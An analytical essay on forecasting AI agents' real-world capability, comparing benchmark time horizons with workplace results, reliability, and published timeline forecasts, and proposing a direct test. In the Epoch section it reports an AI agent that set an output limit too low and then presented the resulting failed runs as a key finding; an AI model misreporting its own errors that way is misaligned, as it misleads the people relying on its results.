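### When people grade the work

OpenAI uses an AI system to judge success, but Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, had people grade agents on its own work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results for six leading models on five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to an agent.

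None of the work that scored 65% was acceptable without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

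The share of requirements an agent meets can be a misleading measure of how close a task is to automation. Suppose an acceptable report has to meet 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only 36% of its reports are acceptable. Raising the 95% to 99%, a gain of four points, more than doubles the share of acceptable reports, to 82%. Deployment can therefore lag far behind test scores for a long time and then catch up quickly.

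Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its evaluation, because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping mastered tasks is sensible for a test of what remains to be done, but it makes the results unsuitable for measuring a trend, because the average then covers only the harder tasks.

In November, Epoch tested six models on its own work, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam derives his benchmark horizons from that index.

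Agents show a similar shortfall on simpler office chores. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks that agents carry out from short requests in realistic workspaces full of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and calendar exports. The best models completed about six in ten. Omitted information played a part in 51% of failures, and in 87% of those cases (about 44% of all failures) the agent had already found the information. Receipts and calendar exports don't change while an agent reads them, so these failures have little to do with a changing environment.

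### The same task twice

An agent that succeeds at a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* presents further results, covering 24 months of model releases, from the project that found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy.

Pass@$k$ is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^$k$ is the share it solves every time. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others scores 60% on both measures. Both agents have the same average success rate, so their time horizons could be identical, but a company could safely delegate work only to the second agent, and only the tasks it always solves.

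The Princeton team found a substantial difference between the two measures for every model. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 75% in one test, but only 49% when the testers repeated the tasks twice more. If the 49% is the share of tasks it passed on all three runs, the model is quite different from the first imaginary agent, since three independent attempts at its average success rate of 62.5% would all succeed only 24% of the time. It would then be reliable on about half of the tasks and fail often or always on the rest.

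Larger models aren't clearly more consistent from run to run. Smaller ones are often as consistent or more so, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a problem. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but take them in a different order. The order of two checks often doesn't matter on a static task, but order may matter a good deal when a price can change between the check and the purchase. This kind of inconsistency could therefore be a bigger problem in a changing environment than the Princeton tests show.

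Agents' average stated confidence has also moved closer to their actual success rate, but they have not become better at predicting which tasks they will fail. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its average confidence is accurate, but its user still has to check every answer. METR notes that some jobs where mistakes are serious or hard to spot need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. In those jobs, people may be able to delegate very little to agents even if the 50% horizon is growing rapidly.

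In one encouraging Princeton result, most models scored close to the test's maximum at handling technical faults, such as a failing tool, though rewording the instructions still made some of them perform worse. A tool that breaks during a task is a change in the environment, though an obvious one. By contrast, scores on Gaia2, the simulated phone, fell by around half in scenarios with tool failures and spam, but those scenarios also contained distracting events, and many of the models were older. Agents may cope well with obvious faults but less well with changes they have to notice.

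### What the gap consists of

Differences in how well people know the code could account for a large part of the 33-fold gap. Kwa and colleagues used times for people new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. On METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own staff would take, and a similar ratio applies, a three-hour task there might count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. This difference in whose time is measured would account for 46% to 83% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time it estimates, so this is a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that agents did about as well on METR's real issues as the contractors' times would predict.

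Automatic grading also makes agents look more capable on benchmarks than they are in deployment. A program can check that code runs, but not that a chart is easy to read or that a finding is worth reporting, and Epoch's staff marked agents down on the last two. Naam argues that benchmark designers end up with unusually clear-cut tasks because they need ones that a machine can mark as passed or failed. More realistic grading would lower the measured horizon, but it need not change the doubling time if agents improve equally fast at the parts that programs can't check.

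Training on gradable tasks is more likely to affect the slope. Companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so METR points out that test designers would overestimate real performance unless they built more realistic environments than the companies do. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. The tasks' subjects were public, and many were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which companies were already working on. A company could considerably raise its measured horizon by training on such problems, without intending to.

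A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, which the essay also criticises, because other curves produce the same trend. This answers the essay's statistical criticism but not its criticism about training. OpenAI's records are better evidence, because they cover work that nobody had selected for a test, and success on tasks lasting several hours rose about as fast there as on the benchmark. However, that work was research engineering, which AI companies know best and most want to automate, so there is less reason to expect the same growth in accounting or purchasing.

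Inconsistency lowers success most at high reliability, so slow progress in reducing it would widen the gap at 80% while barely affecting the 50% horizon. This pattern appears in OpenAI's data, which cover only two months. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because METR's 80% horizons also come from repeated attempts and have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons.

None of these sources attributes any specific share of the gap to conditions that change during the task or to people who adapt to the agent. The gap could be this large without either effect. Multiplying the factor of 5 to 18 for context by the factor of 5 from the hypothetical case where 15% of tasks are impossible gives 25 to 90, a range that includes the 33-fold difference. Both factors are uncertain, and they may overlap, since an agent without context will find more tasks impossible. Still, anyone who attributes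 the deployment gap to a changing world has to explain why these other causes don't account for all of it.

Some of the failures in the figures could still result from tasks changing partway through. When a researcher learns something new halfway through a task and sends the agent a revised instruction, OpenAI's measure may record an intervention, and the task no longer counts as completed unaided. A correction to a careless mistake would be recorded the same way. The published figures don't separate interventions by reason, so change might account for a tenth of the failures on long tasks or for half of them.

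The figures also reflect adaptation, but most of it helps the agent. OpenAI's researchers learn what agents are good at and choose their tasks accordingly, which raises success rates. They gain nothing by making the agent fail, unlike the customers who talked Project Vend's shopkeeper into giving away its stock. Success rates at OpenAI can therefore keep rising without a bank or retailer learning much about how an agent would perform against people who profit from its mistakes.

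## How should a forecaster use the trend, and how could it be tested directly?

A forecaster who believes that a changing environment causes only a level gap can convert the gap into a delay in one line. A horizon that is shorter by a factor $G$ has to double $\log_2 G$ more times to catch up, so with a doubling time of $D$

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 G$$

The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work is about 5.0 doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. The 133-fold gap is 7.1 doublings, or 25 months. Misjudging the size of a level gap therefore changes the forecast date fairly little. If the true gap is twice the estimate, the date moves by 3.6 months.

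The forecast depends on the future doubling time, though. The essay *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow to its earlier rate of one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. The November figures show no such slowdown, but if it happened, closing a 33-fold gap would take 35 months instead of 18.

A growth gap costs much more. If the doubling time in the changing environment is $D'$, today's static horizon is $h$ and the target is $H$, then

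$$\text{delay} = D' \log_2 G + (D' - D)\log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

The last term grows with the length of the target task. The table gives the months until agents reach each target, assuming a static 80% horizon of eight hours today. The 55-hour ceiling from the hazard-rate illustration becomes 18 hours in the last column because the table uses 80% success instead of 50%.

| Target 80% horizon | Static tasks | 33-fold level gap | Same gap, doubling time twice as long | Same gap, ceiling of 18 hours |
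|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | now | 18 | 36 | 21 |
| 40 hours | 8 | 27 | 53 | never |
| 167 hours | 16 | 34 | 68 | never |

The ceiling delays the eight-hour target by only three months but rules out the 40-hour one. People can therefore mostly ignore the possibility of such a ceiling when planning for day-long tasks, but not when planning for month-long projects.

### How published forecasts correct for the gap

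The most detailed corrections come from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

One of their methods extends METR's trend to the horizon such a system would need. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, measured by how long the best people take, but that the equivalent horizon on METR's suite was ten years. That is 20 times as long, or about 19 months of progress at the 4.5-month doubling time they assumed. His 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of almost 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress at the same rate.

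The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, and adds an estimated number of months for each remaining difference between those problems and real work. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and the model then shortens this total to account for AI speeding up research during that time.

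None of these gaps accounts specifically for changing conditions. But two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who estimated the feedback gap at 18.3 months, reasoned that an agent would need memory and judgment to serve dozens of people whose goals are hard to read and keep changing.

Jurkovic also measured a delay without converting results into time horizons. He took the best success rate on METR's messier tasks and looked up when models had first passed that rate on the tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks, though both figures come from very few tasks. A forecaster could make the same comparison for any changing task that has a static version.

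A forecast that sums the gaps depends on how complete the list of gaps is. *Comments on AI 2027* discusses the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. Lifland allows 5.5 months for overlooked gaps, but the data don't show how large that allowance should be.

The group has revised its forecasts several times. In May 2025, Lifland moved his medians 15 to 18 months later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced both methods with one that extends METR's trend to a guessed time horizon requirement, adjusting for changes in investment and for AI's own contribution to research. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mostly because of new assumptions about how much AI contributes to research.

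In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, by about a year and a half. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their doubling times, and Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, changing that guess alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

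By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

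Extrapolating uplift avoids the gap between benchmark and workplace because uplift is measured in the workplace. But it is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR experiment gave 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Three months later they revised the forecast again, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given the speedup METR estimated a probability below 4%. All these corrections concern AI research, which the group knows well and has unusually good data on. A forecaster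 making a correction for purchasing or fraud prevention would have far less knowledge and data to work from.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters who discounted the trend have usually done worse than those who trusted it. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. In November, METR reportedly measured a horizon of one work week, which is near the top of her January range but far below her new guess, so she may have overcorrected. However, the task suites differ, and the newer one includes more tasks that depend on judgment.

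In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. He attributes many of his other misses to hedging between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster one continued.

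Some forecasts have also been too high. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was a little over two hours. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

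This record is a good reason not to assume the static trend is about to slow down. It is much weaker evidence about changing environments, because most of the scored questions concerned benchmarks or revenue. For example, a forecaster could predict METR's next measurement perfectly without knowing whether an agent can handle a supplier who lies.

Revenue is more informative than a benchmark score, since customers work in a changing world and can stop paying. But revenue can also grow quickly because more programmers buy the same coding agent, even if agents get no better at dealing with change. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That could be because agents do much worse in real jobs than on benchmarks, or because companies are slow to adopt agents that already work.

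The grades for *AI 2027* are weak evidence of a gap. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, while the speed-up of AI companies' own software research was behind schedule. They attribute most of that shortfall to having lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so it isn't clear evidence of slower growth. METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario.

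### A procedure, and two cases

A forecaster who needs a date for a particular setting can work through four steps:

1. Classify the setting by how often something relevant changes during a typical job, and by who adapts to the agent and what they gain from it.
2. Find the nearest evidence. Results for several generations of models are worth more than one recent score.
3. State a range for the level gap and a range for the ratio between the two doubling times, and say whether a ceiling is plausible.
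4. Name an observation that would change those ranges, before seeing it.

**Maintaining a software service.** Suppose a company wants an agent that can do week-long maintenance jobs on a running website with a 50% chance of success. Changes that affect the work happen daily, as colleagues edit the code, libraries release new versions and traffic rises and falls. Attackers are almost the only people who gain from the agent's mistakes, so security deserves a separate forecast.

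The closest evidence is OpenAI's record of delegated research work. A rough calculation from its October success rates gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, compared with about 40 hours on METR's suite, an 18-fold gap. Some of that gap probably reflects how OpenAI estimates human time, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Stricter grading alone would still leave a gap. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. An agent that passes the tests half the time would therefore produce acceptable work 25% of the time. On METR's average curve, making the tasks 3.6 times as long would cause the same drop.

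A reasonable range for the level gap is therefore 4-fold to 33-fold. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months on the slower of the two estimates, so the doubling time might be 1 to 1.4 times METR's. Agents would then reach the week-long horizon in 7 to 25 months, between mid-2027 and early 2029. A ceiling seems unlikely here, since agents already do well at monitoring training runs, which change constantly.

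OpenAI's next figures could narrow the range. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. On METR's average curve, that share should rise to about 59% by April 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and to about 47% if it doubles every 7.2 months. A figure still close to 35% would suggest a ceiling, provided researchers were delegating the same mix of work.

In negotiations with suppliers, prices and stock levels change every week, but the main difference from software is that the supplier earns more when the agent bargains badly. Suppliers also remember what works, so a sales team that meets the same agent at fifty customers can try a tactic on one and use it on the other forty-nine.

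None of the evidence measures a time horizon. The record balance on Vending-Bench 2 took about nine months to double, 2.5 times METR's current doubling time for time horizons, and most of the suppliers in that simulation don't learn. Agents in Magentic Marketplace tended to accept the first offer, and Project Vend's customers found new ways to get discounts after each round of fixes.

Any range for the level gap is a guess. METR's 40-fold to 100-fold gap for computer use shows how much horizons can differ between two kinds of work, so 10-fold to 100-fold is a plausible starting point. If the doubling time is between 1 and 2.5 times METR's, agents would take one to five years to match today's static horizon in changing environments. There is also a real possibility that their horizon in those environments will hit a ceiling.

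Because the range is so wide, a forecaster should forecast each part of the job separately. Reordering printer paper from a supplier who rarely deals with the agent belongs near the short end of the range. For negotiating annual contracts with professional sales teams, the forecaster should give no date until someone has measured how agents perform over repeated negotiations.

The most useful test would compare the prices an unchanged agent and a human buyer get from the same suppliers over a year. If the agent's prices get steadily worse relative to the human's, the suppliers are learning faster than it is. A more hopeful sign would be an agent that learns on the job. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of serving customers, while still running on the same model. On METR's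 average curve, going from 50% failure to 25% equals about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon, so a month of experience would help as much as six or seven months of model improvements.

### A direct test

Much of this guesswork could be replaced by an experiment that gives people and agents the same tasks in versions that differ only in how the environment behaves. For example, the task might be to buy the parts for fifty bicycles within a budget:

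- **Frozen:** prices and stock stay the same until the participant orders something.
- **Drifting:** a recorded sequence of events raises some prices and discontinues a part, at the same times for every participant.
- **Fixed opponent:** the sellers bargain, but always by the same rules.
- **Learning opponent:** the sellers have practised against this particular participant's model and kept the tactics that worked.

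Testers should reset the learning sellers to the same starting point before each model's practice rounds, and give them the same number of rounds against every model. Otherwise the last model tested would face the best-trained sellers. They should also test every model against the fixed sellers, because from results against learning sellers alone, they couldn't tell a weaker agent from a stronger opponent.

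Skilled people need to do the versions under the same conditions, with a different group randomly assigned to each, because someone who has bought the bicycle parts once knows too much to do it again. If the drifting version takes people twice as long, an agent that also does worse on it may have lost nothing relative to them. Researchers should therefore report each agent's horizon both in human times from the frozen version, which shows the total effect of change, and in human times from the version the agent attempted, which shows the effect relative to people.

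Researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon in a changing version against the logarithm of its horizon in the frozen version. As with the image classifiers, the slope and shape of the line help to distinguish a level gap, a growth gap and a ceiling. If developers keep their old models available, researchers can test models released over two years in a few weeks.

The number of tasks needed depends on how small a growth gap the test should detect. A success rate near 50% on $N$ tasks has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{N}$ in logits. Comparing an old and a new model in two versions involves four such rates, so the standard error of the comparison is about $4/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the horizon in the frozen version has doubled four times between the two models. If the doubling time is twice as long in the changing version, the horizon there would be two doublings, or 1.2 logits, behind.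 With about 45 tasks, that gap would be twice the standard error. Detecting a doubling time a quarter longer by the same standard would take about 280 tasks. Using the same tasks in both versions should reduce these numbers somewhat, because differences in difficulty partly cancel.

Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are a poor choice, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises in that range. Researchers can find a ceiling without month-long tasks by making the environment change more often. In the hazard-rate illustration, changing the environment once an hour instead of once every eight hours would lower the ceiling from 55 hours to 7.

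A budget for 60 tasks averaging six hours might look like this, assuming $100 an hour for people and $50 for each agent run:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks, 60 hours each | 3,600 hours | $360,000 |
| Timing three people on each of four versions | 4,320 hours | $432,000 |
| Testing six models, four attempts per version | 5,760 runs | $288,000 |
| Letting sellers practise 40 times per task and model | 14,400 runs | $720,000 |
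| Total | | $1.8 million |

The price of a run is the least certain figure. One run of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Letting the sellers practise equally against people would take another 14,400 hours, or $1.4 million. Testers could save money by timing fewer people, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times barely affect doubling times.

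### What already exists

Several projects include parts of this design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on the same problem, speeding up a script that trains a model. After about 4.4 hours, people with Fable 5 had matched what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The test above needs the same random assignment to model generations, but METR's pilot used a single task that didn't change.

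Forecasting tournaments compare people and agents in a world that changes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions about future events. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a difference well within chance. This is encouraging evidence that agents can catch up with people in a changing environment. But the gap widened before it narrowed, the questions were different each season, and there was no frozen version for comparison, so we can't estimate a doubling time from these results. The events also don't react to the forecasts the way a supplier reacts to a bid.

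Testing adaptability on its own would take far fewer resources. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built small, automatically generated tests of abilities that they think long tasks depend on, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes only about ten steps predicted results on many evaluations that take hundreds.

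If adaptability rises with skill at fixing bugs, the share of fatal changes should fall as models improve, which favours a level gap. But SWE-bench is static, and better models tend to do better on almost any test, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptable agents do well when conditions change. The predictions also had large error bars. Running the same small tests alongside the drifting and learning versions would show whether adaptability predicts the size of the drop.

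FutureSim could give a first result for drifting conditions without new tasks. It already compares an agent that has only the first day's news with one that receives new articles daily. Running models from 2024 to 2026 through both setups would show whether newer models gain more from following events. The most recent models would need a new archive, since they may have learned the outcomes in training.
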